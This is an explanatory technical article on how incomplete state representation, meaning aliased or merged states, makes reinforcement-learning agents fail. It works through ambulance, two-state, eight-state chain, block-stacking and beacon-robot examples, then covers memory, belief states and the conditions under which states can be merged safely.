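# Incomplete state representation as a cause of agent failure

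## How a missing feature makes different situations look the same

Incomplete state representation is a condition in which an agent acts on a description of the world that leaves out something the right action depends on. An agent here is any system that repeatedly takes in information and picks an action, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a program that operates a computer. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example that contains the whole mechanism. Engineers train a self-driving car in a simulator that covers steering, turning and stopping but contains no ambulances or fire engines. The car then goes out on real roads. A road with an ambulance nearby and the same road without one produce the same description inside the car, because nothing in that description stands for emergency vehicles. One description leads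 to one action, so the car keeps driving in both cases, although in one of them it should pull over. More practice in the same simulator cannot fix this, however long it runs. (The example served as motivation for experiments with agents in two simple games.)

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. The *state* is everything about the world at a moment that affects what happens next and how good each action's outcome is. An *observation* is what the agent receives through its sensors or other inputs at that moment. A *feature* is one variable in the agent's description of the world, such as a position, a speed or an object type. The *representation* is the whole description, which the agent uses to choose its action. Formally, it is a map from each state, or each history of observations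 and actions, to a description. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A *reward* is a number that scores how good an outcome was, and a *loss* is the same kind of number with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes two standard models that connect these terms. In a *Markov decision process*, the agent always knows the current state. Each action earns a reward and leads to the next state with a fixed probability that depends only on the current state and the action. In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the agent receives observations instead of the state. Robots and self-driving cars normally fit the second model because their sensors do not capture everything relevant (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling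 MARL Systems*).

The simplest agent for a POMDP is *memoryless*, meaning it chooses each action from the latest observation alone. A memoryless robot navigating an office building would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues called "hardly a promising approach". A better agent keeps a *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given everything it has seen and done.

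Their small example shows how a belief state uses an agent's history to help distinguish places that look the same. Four squares are in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a blocked move leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with a one-third probability on each ordinary square. It moves east and does not see the goal, which changes the probabilities to 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are about 10%, 16% and 74%.

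Memory can help an agent tell look-alike states apart only if the features it recorded on the way to them differed. A self-driving car with no feature for ambulances can store an hour of driving and still have no information about ambulances, unless another feature, such as vehicle size or colour, correlates with their presence.

### Aliasing and action conflict

*Aliasing* occurs when two or more distinct states receive the same description. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for this, using a program that moved coloured blocks. The program attended to at most two objects at a time, through pointers called markers, and received 20 bits of input about them and the scene. Different arrangements of blocks therefore produced the same 20 bits whenever the markers rested on parts of the scene that looked alike.

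*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) uses "aliasing" more narrowly, for indistinguishable situations that require different responses. Its example is a robot that can see only forward and should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it. Most states that look alike do no harm, so this report uses "aliasing" for any merging of states and a separate term for the harmful cases. A *cell* is the set of all states or histories that share one description. An *action conflict* is a cell in which no single action is best for every state that can occur in it.

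Current systems have the same problem. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) concerns models that predict what a computer screen will show after a click or keystroke. Two histories can end on the same screen but leave the software in different hidden states, so the same action has different results. For example, the result of pressing "paste" depends on what is on the clipboard, which the screen may not show. For robots, *IntentVLA* (2026) describes a set of manipulation tasks in which nearly identical camera views call for different next actions. It took views from ambiguous stretches of these tasks, used a vision-language model to find the five most similar views to each, and counted how many belonged to a different intent. On average, 49.7% did, and 51.3% did with a second model. The designers sought out ambiguous tasks, so these figures don't estimate how often robots in general meet them,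 but they do show that the current image can carry very little information about which action comes next.

### What the merging costs

Suppose the agent makes a single decision. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, and $\ell(s,a)$ the loss from taking action $a$ in that state. An agent that sees the full state can pick the best action state by state. An agent that has only the description $u$ must pick one action for the whole cell $H_u$. The *aliasing regret* is the extra expected loss of the best policy that uses the representation, compared with the best policy that sees the full state. It splits up cell by cell:

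$$\text{aliasing regret} = \sum_{u}\Big[\min_{a}\sum_{s\in H_u} p(s)\,\ell(s,a)\;-\;\sum_{s\in H_u} p(s)\,\min_{a}\ell(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is the loss from the best single action for the cell, and the second is the loss from choosing the best action separately in each state.

Aliasing regret is zero exactly when every cell has an action that is best in all its possible states, or in other words when no cell contains an action conflict. If $a^*$ is the best single action for a cell, then in any state $s$ of that cell it does no better than the best action for that state, so $\min_a \ell(s,a)\le \ell(s,a^*)$. Multiplying by $p(s)$ and adding up over the cell shows that no bracket can be negative. A bracket is zero only if the two sides are equal in every state that has positive probability, which means that $a^*$ is best in all of them. Conversely, if some action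 is best in all of them, the two terms in the bracket are equal and the bracket is zero.

Most omissions are harmless because the missing feature doesn't affect what the agent should do. A self-driving car's description of its surroundings can leave out the colour of parked cars, the writing on shop signs and the shape of the clouds. A huge number of different situations then share the same description, but the car drives no worse for treating them alike.

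The condition depends on the probabilities as well as on the representation. States that never occur drop out of the sums. In the simulator without ambulances, the probability of an ambulance is zero, so leaving ambulances out of the representation causes no regret there, and no measurement inside the simulator could find any. On a real road, the same representation has a conflict. The condition also depends on the loss. If the loss counts only journey time, leaving out ambulances may not increase it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, makes this point about safety: the fact that a feature is irrelevant to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety cost.

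This mathematics is not new. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of data is better than another for making decisions. He used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, every risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. A representation that merges states works like a less informative experiment. Statisticians call it a garbling of the original, and in the words of QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, "a garbling cannot restore what it discards". Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, gives a recent statement of the cell-by-cell formula, credits it to this tradition and claims no novelty for it. Blackwell's ordering covers all decision problems, while the formula covers one environment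 with one loss, so a representation can discard a great deal and still be perfectly good for its task.

Huang sums over histories, so the regret counts only information that the representation discarded from the agent's own record. The sum over states used above also counts information that never reached the agent. For example, a car with no sensor that responds to ambulances can have zero regret when the sum is over histories but substantial regret when it is over states.

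A safety engineer may accept any valid action rather than the best one. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a policy that always acts validly exists exactly when, for every observation, all the worlds that could have produced it share at least one valid action. When $k$ worlds produce the same observation and no two of them share a valid action, even a randomised policy cannot guarantee a success rate above $1/k$. Debate among several agents does not help if none of them receives a new observation.

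### The ambulance in numbers

The penalties in this version of the ambulance example are invented: 100 for driving on past an ambulance, 1 for pulling over when there is none, and 0 for the right action in either case. One in 1,000 scenes that share this description has an ambulance in it.

| Action | Loss with an ambulance | Loss without one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
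| Pull over | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

An agent that can see the ambulance has zero aliasing regret. An agent that can't see it must choose the same action whether or not an ambulance is there. Driving on is the better choice by a factor of almost ten, but it still leaves the agent with an aliasing regret of 0.1 per scene.

With $p$ for the probability of an ambulance, driving on costs $100p$ on average and pulling over costs $1-p$. Pulling over becomes better only when $100p > 1-p$, that is, when $p$ exceeds $1/101$, or just under 1%. The regret is the smaller of the two costs. It rises from zero as ambulances become more common, peaks at about 0.99 when $p$ is $1/101$, and then falls, since an agent that pulls over every time is wrong less and less often. (If both mistakes cost 1, the regret is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, as Huang works out, and the peak sits at one half. A lopsided cost pulls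 the peak towards the rare event.)

So the dangerous act can be the best one available to the agent, even though nothing in the car has malfunctioned. A learning algorithm that minimises average loss over these scenes will learn to keep driving, and a stronger algorithm will only learn this sooner. Even adding ambulances to the simulator at their true rate would not change this policy, as long as the description has no feature for them.

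Suppose the car has a third action, slowing down and keeping to the side, with a loss of 0.05 in every scene. This becomes the best choice when the car can't tell the two states apart, and it halves the average loss. The action conflict remains because slowing down isn't the best action in either state, but the car now has an option that is tolerable in both, as Heng's condition requires. Whether a real car has such an option depends on the roads and traffic, and it may not have one when an ambulance is close behind.

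The calculation also shows how a good average can hide the problem. The blind car takes the right action in 99.9% of scenes. A test on 1,000 randomly drawn scenes has about a 37% chance of containing no ambulance, and the car would then get a perfect score. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general version for models that predict what an action will do. If two situations share a description, any fixed prediction must be wrong in at least one of them by at least half the difference between their true outcomes. The cost of driving on is either 100 or 0, so the error must be at least 50 in one of the two situations. This is a worst-case error, and rare aliased situations may barely change the average. A model that always predicts zero is exactly right in 999 scenes out of 1,000, so its average error is only 0.1.

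An agent may be unable to tell from its own records whether the states it merges need different actions. Huang constructs two environments that produce identical logs of observations and actions and differ only in their losses. In one, the merged states need different actions, while in the other a single action suits both. If the log does not record losses, and the two environments are equally likely beforehand, no test on the log can identify the environment with better than 50% accuracy. A car has much the same problem if it logs its speed and position but never receives information about what happened to the patient in the ambulance.

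### How a feature goes missing

A feature can be missing for five different reasons.

- The agent has no sensor for it: a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers the shape of an object but not its colour.
- The designer left it out: Whitehead and Ballard gave their program two markers, so it could not solve a problem in which a decision turned on three separate blocks.
- It was absent from training, like the ambulances in the simulator, so the agent never learned to represent it or what to do about it.
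- The agent compressed it away: a learned summary of the sensor data kept enough to predict the average reward and dropped the detail that signalled a hazard.
- The agent forgot it: an earlier observation showed the hazard, but the memory no longer held it when the decision came.

The reasons can overlap. A designer who builds a simulator without ambulances will probably not think to include an ambulance feature in the description either, and adding only one of the two would help little. Different reasons also call for different repairs. Adding a camera does not help a car whose software discards the camera's data. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and treat later stages only as places the error passed through. They add that this rule may not identify a unique cause for every reported failure.

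All five differ from failures in which the agent had the information but did not use it. If a model correctly predicts a collision and the planner picks that route anyway, Wang and colleagues class the failure as a planning fault. The representation was adequate, so an extra sensor or feature would not have helped.

In one of Heng's experiments, a language model had to work out the current value of a setting that three teams had changed, reverted and changed again. When the model could see the last event, it solved all 40 tasks. When Heng hid that event, three different histories produced the same log, so a guess would be right one time in three. The model then solved between 12 and 17 of the 40, whether it reasoned for longer, consulted reviewers or took a majority vote, and none of these variants did significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought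 the score back to 40, which is strong evidence that the missing fact caused the failure.

The other experiment gave a team of three language-model agents a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams broke the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total broke it in four of five. The violations stopped only when the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but it shows that letting agents see the count did not reliably prevent violations. Heng attributes this to the limit belonging to the team, with no single agent responsible for it.

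Outside a laboratory, the two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart. In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it had identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and it demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). These incidents may not be real cases of the ambulance example, because a car that has no feature for an ambulance and a car that detects one but plans badly can block the same street in the same way. To tell which happened, an investigator needs a record of what the car's description contained at that moment, or a rerun of the scene with the feature supplied.

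## Two small problems in which merged states defeat a learner

The cause of a failure is much easier to identify in two problems from the early 1990s, which have so few states that anyone can check them by hand. In one, confusing two states deprives an agent of almost all the reward it could have earned. In the other, a standard learning algorithm fails even though the two confused states call for the same action, so confusing them should do no harm.

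### Two states and one observation

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a world with two states, a and b, and two actions, A and B. The agent receives the same observation in both states. Action A always leads to state a, and action B to state b. The agent earns $R$ if its action changes the state and loses $R$ if it doesn't.

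| | Take A | Take B |
|---|---|---|
| In state a | lose $R$, stay in a | earn $R$, move to b |
| In state b | earn $R$, move to a | lose $R$, stay in b |

The run never ends, and a payoff $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that sees the state can change it every time, so it earns $R$ at every step, for a total of $R + \gamma R + \gamma^2 R + \dots = R/(1-\gamma)$.

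A memoryless agent has only one observation to react to. Unless it randomises, it must repeat the same action forever. At best, its first action changes the state and earns $R$. After that the same action leaves the world where it is and loses $R$ every time, for a total of $R - \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$. The loss from confusing the two states is therefore

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\left(R-\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\right)=\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}.$$

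With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is 18:

| Policy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| See the state and change it every time | 10 |
| Alternate between A and B | 8 or 10, depending on the starting state |
| Flip a fair coin at every step | 0 on average |
| Always take the same action | −8 or −10, depending on the starting state |

The loss has no upper bound, because it grows in proportion to $R$ and without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no basis for the general hope that reinforcement learning degrades gracefully as more of the state goes missing. Doubling $R$ only changes the units, though, so it is more informative to compare the loss with the range of possible totals. Here the totals run from −10 to 10, and the agent loses 18 of those 20 points by confusing the states. In general the loss is a fraction $\gamma$ of the range, so an agent that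 weights future rewards heavily can lose nearly all of it.

### Why a coin flip helps and memory helps more

In a one-off decision, randomising can't beat the best single action, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of the actions it mixes. Randomising helps here because the agent's actions change the state of the world. An agent that keeps taking A keeps the world in state a, the one state where A is wrong.

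Suppose the agent takes A with probability $q$ at every step. After the first step, it earns $R$ whenever its action differs from the previous one, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$, and loses $R$ otherwise. Its average payoff per step is

$$2q(1-q)R-\big(1-2q(1-q)\big)R=-(2q-1)^2R.$$

This is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $q$ is one half. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, ran a learning algorithm on this problem with $R=1$. The algorithm started out taking A 10% of the time, which by the formula loses 0.64 per step. Over 50,000 steps, its probabilities moved close to one half.

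An agent with memory does better because its last action determines the state. After A the world is in state a, wherever it was before, so B is the right action next. An agent that alternates can be wrong only on its first step, and it earns at least $-R+\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which is 8 in the example. It needs only a record of its own actions to do this, even though its observation never changes.

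Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also fails on this problem. It keeps an estimated value for each pair of observation and action. After every step it moves the estimate towards the payoff plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate at the next observation. Singh and colleagues proved that if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, the estimates settle on averages over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. Suppose the agent explores by taking A nine times in ten. The world is then in state a 90% of the time, where B is the right action, so B earns $0.9-0.1=0.8$ on average. Q-learning values B at $0.8/(1-0.9)=8$ and A at 6.4. An agent that therefore always takes B will earn −8 at best.

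Merged states can also make it unclear which policy is best. When an agent sees the full state, some policy is always best from every state. Singh and colleagues gave examples with merged states in which no memoryless policy is best from every state, because raising the value of one state lowers the value of another. They recommended judging policies by average payoff per step, which gives a single number to maximise.

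### A chain of eight states

Whitehead and Ballard described a problem in which the merged states need the same action, rather than opposite actions as in the two-state problem. Eight states form a row, with seven numbered 0 to 6 and the goal at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and it earns 5,000 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. It can tell all the states apart except 2 and 5, which share one description.

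Moving right is best in every state, including 2 and 5, so there is no action conflict and the aliasing regret is zero. An engineer who knew the answer could write the optimal policy in this representation, but learning it is difficult.

Suppose the agent starts out with the optimal policy and estimates the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward it can expect from there. It uses one-step learning, as Q-learning does: it values a state at $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next one, or at 5,000 if the next state is the goal. Each trip from state 0 passes through state 2 once and state 5 once, so the shared description gets an equal mixture of the two. If $x$ is its value, then state 4 is worth $\gamma x$, state 3 is worth $\gamma^2 x$, and

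$$x=\tfrac12\gamma\cdot\gamma^2x+\tfrac12\gamma\cdot 5000.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ this gives $x=2250/0.6355$, or about 3,541. (Whitehead and Ballard's own figures use 0.8, and the pattern is the same.)

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2,657 | 2,952 | 3,281 | 3,645 | 4,050 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Learned value | 2,868 | 3,186 | 3,541 | 2,868 | 3,186 | 3,541 | 5,000 |

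The true values climb steadily towards the goal, but the learned values have a false peak at state 2, followed by a dip. From state 3, moving left appears to be worth $0.9\times 3{,}541$, or about 3,186, while moving right appears to be worth only $0.9\times 3{,}186$, or about 2,868, so the agent turns back. Moving right is actually worth 3,645, and moving left is worth 2,952.

Moving left from state 3 reaches the shared description in one step, and moving right reaches it in two. The learner has a single value for that description, so the shorter route looks better for any positive reward, any discount factor below 1 and any mixture of visits that includes some to state 5.

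Once the agent acts on these estimates, it moves left from state 3 to state 2, then right to state 3, and repeats. It no longer reaches state 5 except through occasional exploratory moves. The value of the shared description now comes almost entirely from state 2, where no reward follows, so it falls. When it drops below the value of state 4, moving right from state 3 looks better again. The agent starts reaching the goal, its visits to state 5 push the shared value back up, and the false peak returns. Whitehead and Ballard reported that the learner oscillates among policies in this way and never settles.

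The agent makes its mistake in state 3, even though it identifies that state perfectly. One-step learning builds each state's estimate from the estimate for the next state, so an error in how one state is described spreads to the estimates for states that are described correctly. Someone who inspected only the agent's description of state 3 would find it complete and miss the cause of the mistake.

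A learner that waited until the end of each trip and used the total reward it collected would not make this mistake, because in state 3 it would record 3,645 for moving right and 2,952 for turning back once. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling recommended leaning towards such whole-trip estimates when states are merged, and noted that Q-learning can fail to converge even on very simple problems of this kind. Merging states that share a best action is therefore not always safe for a one-step learner. Whitehead and Ballard called a description consistent only if all the states it covers also have the same optimal value, and states 2 and 5 don't. The next section gives more general conditions.

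### When attention causes the merging

The merging is fixed in the chain, but in Whitehead and Ballard's block-stacking program it depended on where the program looked. The program faced a pile of four blocks, one of them green, and received a reward of 5,000 for picking up the green one. It had two markers. One set where the robot's hand would act, and the other, the attention marker, only gathered information. When the attention marker was on the green block, the description included the number of blocks on top of it, so the program could tell how much unstacking remained. When the marker was on a blue block, piles that needed different amounts of unstacking could look identical.

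The learner must look at the right blocks to learn the task, but it cannot identify those blocks until it has learned something about the task.

Their remedy was to have the program observe each scene in several ways. After each overt action, such as grasping a block, the program shifted its attention four times, which gave it up to five descriptions of the same scene. It then usually chose the pair of description and action with the highest estimated value. If the outcome fell short of that estimate, the program reset the estimate to zero. In a world without chance, a consistent description always leads to the same result, so the program stops overestimating its value once it has learned the right one. (This assumes that the states closer to the goal already have consistent descriptions too.) The value of an inconsistent description is an average over different states, so it is too high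 whenever the program is in one of the worse ones. Eventually the outcome falls short and the program resets the estimate, which allows it to choose another description.

Whitehead and Ballard ran the program 200 times, with 1,000 random piles in each run. The program gave up on a pile after 30 overt actions. At first it failed on almost every pile except some in which the green block was already clear. Its performance on those easy piles improved at once, but on piles with three blocks on top of the green one it took 70 to 80 trials to improve at all. By the end it failed on fewer than 5% of piles overall and about 10% of the hardest ones. It needed just under 12 overt actions per pile, which they put at about 125% of the optimum. Part of the excess came from the 10% of actions it chose at random. When they added up to 20 other blocks to the scene, the results were only slightly worse.

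The resets never stopped, though, and after 1,000 piles the program still overestimated about 5% of the time in the easiest states and about 45% in the hardest. The researchers attributed part of this to chain reactions, in which one reset near the goal makes the estimates further back look too high as well.

The method works only in deterministic tasks. If a stack occasionally topples by chance, even a perfect description will sometimes give too high an estimate, and the program will discard that description. Whitehead and Ballard warned that one such accident could ruin an otherwise perfect policy. They suggested tolerating small or rare shortfalls but had not tested the idea. The method also needs at least one consistent description of every state, so it cannot work on their own chain, where the agent's only description of state 2 also describes state 5.

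### Telling states apart by their history

The block-stacking program had no memory either. Whitehead and Ballard gave the example of a bus driver who must remember hearing the exit bell until the next stop, where nothing in view shows that it rang. In the chain, a very short memory is enough, because an agent that has just come from state 1 or 3 must be in state 2, and one that has just come from state 4 or 6 must be in state 5.

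The general method is to track a belief state, as in the earlier example with four squares. If $b(s)$ is the agent's probability for state $s$ before it takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, its new probability for state $s'$ is

$$b'(s')=\eta\,P(o\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $P(o\mid s')$ weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and $\eta$ rescales the results so they add up to one. In the two-state problem, an agent that starts with even odds and takes A then assigns probability 1 to state a, because A leads there from both states.

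To use this formula, the agent needs to know how the world changes and what each state looks like, but a learner starts out knowing neither. Chrisman had the agent learn a predictive model alongside the policy, so that it could keep track of things it can't currently see. According to *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models* (Wierstra and Wiering, 2004), this model separated states by what the agent would observe, so it could not distinguish parts of the world that look alike but differ in reward. Chrisman conjectured that no method could distinguish states by reward. The next year, McCallum's *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* refuted the conjecture with a method that splits a state only when doing so helps predict future reward. An agent using this method creates as much memory as its task needs and doesn't try to model everything it can perceive.

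McCallum's test considered only the previous step, so it failed on problems that required a longer memory. He later built decision trees that could include earlier steps where this helped. Wierstra and Wiering instead had their model predict future reward together with observations. They tested it in a maze where the agent sensed only the walls immediately around it. The agent learned the maze, although one of McCallum's later methods had needed only about a quarter as many trials. When they turned off reward prediction, most runs failed to reach the required standard within 100 trials.

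Peshkin and colleagues described a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but can't sense whether it is full. The places in between look the same in both directions. One bit of memory is enough to solve the problem. The cart sets the bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and uses the bit to choose its direction.

Williams and Singh tested randomised memoryless policies on two tasks in which the agent could not see the full state. The first was a standard grid of 11 squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching a penalty square and −0.04 for every other move. The agent sensed only whether there were walls to its east and west and whether it was on the goal or penalty square, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. The best fixed memoryless policy earned 0.024 per step, the randomised policy they trained earned 0.047, and an earlier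 method with memory had earned 0.12. In the second task, the agent assigned incoming jobs to three servers without seeing how busy they were. Sending each job to the server built for its type placed 87% of them, while a learned random mixture placed 95%. Randomising can therefore help when memory is impractical, but in the grid it improved on the best fixed policy by less than a quarter as much as memory did.

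Even the best memoryless policy is hard to find. Littman proved that the problem is NP-hard, as Peshkin and colleagues noted, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. In *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) studied whether an agent can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The question is NP-complete if the agent has a fixed amount of memory, including none, meaning that it is NP-hard but its solutions are easy to check, and it is undecidable if memory is unlimited, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

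They also gave an example in which randomising is nearly as good as seeing the state. An agent that receives no useful observations can wait or commit. Waiting eventually moves the world into a state where committing succeeds, but the agent can't tell when this has happened, and committing too early fails for good. The agent never reaches the goal if it always waits, and fails at once if it always commits. If each wait has an even chance of moving the world and the agent commits with probability 1% at every step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. A lower probability of committing brings success closer to certainty.

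### Neural networks with memory

Modern agents usually use a neural network to learn what to remember. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, demonstrated this early on with Atari video games. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The standard deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, therefore took the last four frames as input. Hausknecht and Stone instead fed in one frame at a time and added a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from step to step. They also hid each frame of Pong completely with probability one half. The recurrent network still played well, and some of its units responded to events that no single frame shows, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

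However, they found that the recurrent network had no systematic advantage over a network that received the last ten frames. On nine ordinary Atari games, it did about as well overall as the standard network, scoring much higher in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and much lower in Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). But when they trained both networks on complete frames and then hid some during testing, the recurrent network lost less of its score.

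Researchers are still working on the same problem in robots. *UniMem* (2026) describes a robot controller that handles aliased camera images by keeping a text record of events and a store of key images. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents tasks in which the robot must count repetitions, recall a property of an object it saw earlier, or track its progress.

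A network with room for the missing information may still not learn to keep it. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on small artificial machines with hidden states. Because he knew each machine exactly, he could check at every step whether the agent's network contained the true state. He paid special attention to machines in which no action ever takes two different states to the same next state. In the two-state problem, by contrast, each action takes both states to the same next state, so remembering one action is enough. On the machines without this shortcut, 86 of 103 agents failed the check, and most of those also earned little reward. A few earned high reward anyway, so high reward doesn't prove that an agent has learned the state.

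It is unclear how often this kind of forgetting does damage outside the laboratory. The studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed compare how well different kinds of network recall earlier events, but they don't measure whether memory failures are linked to harm in systems people use.

### The robot and the beacon

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; released November 2026) describes a robot that must pass safely through a wall in every possible run, so a good average score is not enough. At each step the robot moves one unit to the right and can raise or lower its altitude by up to 1. The wall is seven steps away and has two doors, one between altitudes 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot starts at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6. After its first step it passes a beacon that reports its altitude once,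 with an error of exactly +1 or −1, and the robot never finds out which.

The winning strategy is to remember the reading, add every later adjustment to it, and steer the total to 1.5. For example, a reading of 5 means the robot is at altitude 4 or 6. It moves down by 3.5 over the next four steps, which brings the total to 1.5 and the robot to either 0.5 or 2.5, each of which is inside a door. Readings can be as high as 7, so the robot may have to move by as much as 5.5, and it has six adjustments left to do so.

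Pan and colleagues proved that no memoryless strategy can guarantee a safe passage. A memoryless robot can respond to the reading only while it is at the beacon, by moving up or down by at most 1. Its five later moves depend only on its horizontal position, so they are the same whatever the reading was. That one adjustment can bring readings from a range less than 3 wide into the safe zone between 1 and 2. The readings that leave two altitudes possible cover a range 4 wide, so for some of them the robot can hit the wall. Randomising its moves doesn't help, because the task requires safety in every run.

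The controller must both remember the number and correctly represent what it means. A remembered value of 1.5 means that the robot is at altitude 0.5 or 2.5. If the controller recorded only that the altitude is between 0.5 and 2.5, the record would be true, but it would include altitudes at which the robot would hit the wall between the doors, so nobody could use it to prove the strategy safe. A summary of the agent's uncertainty can therefore leave out something essential, just as a description of the world can.

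Tracking every possible belief exactly usually takes too much computation, since there can be exponentially more beliefs than states, or infinitely many. Pan and colleagues built a tool called Verena that first works out what a controller should store and then how it should act. They tried it on 30 problems in robot navigation, drone and lander control, and network traffic. It settled 29, by finding a safe strategy or proving that none exists, and half took less than about 16 seconds.

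### What memory cannot recover

The robot passes the wall without learning the beacon's error. No later observation depends on that error, so remembering past observations can't reveal it. The belief formula shows why this is true in general. If two possible situations give every later observation the same probability, whatever the agent does, then each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio between them therefore never changes, however long the agent's record becomes.

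For this reason, theorems about what memory can do usually assume that the states leave some trace in the observations. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies when a simple recurrent network can recover the true state, assumes that different states produce different patterns of observations over a fixed number of steps, even if they look identical at any one moment.

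The robot can pass safely without knowing which of its two possible altitudes is correct because they are always 2 units apart, and so are the doors. If the upper door were closed, both altitudes would have to fit through a single opening 1 unit high, which is impossible. Even if the robot remembered the reading perfectly, it would have no safe strategy without a new observation, such as one from a second beacon that reports the altitude without the error.

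## Which features can be left out safely

An agent whose description included every possible feature would never confuse two states, but it would have far too many states to learn about. Whitehead and Ballard considered a description that records the position of every block in a blocks world, and put the number of states for 20 blocks at over forty billion. That figure is much too low, because a single tower of 20 blocks can be stacked in 20! orders, or about $2.4\times10^{18}$. An agent that visited a billion of them every second would need 77 years to see each one once. Basic Q-learning would have to visit every state many times, because what it learns about one tower doesn't carry over to another that differs only in the bottom two blocks.

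Most differences between states don't matter for any given task. A program that has to pick up a green block needs to know how many blocks are on top of it, but not their order. If the description leaves out the order, all stacks of the same height above the green block contribute to the same estimate. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, a study of the same block-stacking task, credits McCallum with observing that partial observability can help learning by hiding irrelevant distinctions as well as hinder it by hiding relevant ones.

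*State abstraction* means deliberately grouping states and treating each group as a single state. The hard part is working out which states an agent can group without losing reward.

### Five conditions for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier methods into five classes according to what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each class guarantees for planning, which calculates a policy from a known model of the merged states, and for Q-learning, which learns only from experience. An *action value* is the expected discounted reward from taking an action and then following some policy, and it is optimal if that policy is optimal.

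| Merged states have the same... | Does planning find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| optimal action values | Yes | Yes |
| best action, with the same value | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| best action only | Not always | Not always |

A grouping that meets one condition also meets every condition below it, so the lower rows allow more merging. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) calls the strictest condition *bisimulation*. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ can share a group only if, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

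$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in G}P(s'\mid s_2,a),$$

where $R$ is the expected reward and $P$ the probability of the next state. Such a grouping keeps the *Markov property*, as *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes. This means that the current description and action are enough to predict the next description and reward, and the earlier history adds nothing.

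Walsh and colleagues used a small grid world to show how much more an agent can discard under the looser conditions. Besides the agent's position, the state includes a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. Raising the counter carries a penalty of 1, and raising the colour carries a penalty of 1 plus its current number, so neither action is ever worth taking. An agent that must preserve the optimal action values can drop the counter but has to keep the colour, because the penalty for raising the colour depends on its current number. If the agent needs only the best action and its value, it can drop the colour too. With $d=100$, the number of states for each grid square falls from 10,000 to 100 and then to 1.

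In this world, the agent's horizontal position alone is enough to express an optimal policy, but a planner that merges all states with the same horizontal position finds a worse policy. Walsh and colleagues concluded that preserving the best action and its value gives the smallest merged models for which optimal planning is guaranteed.

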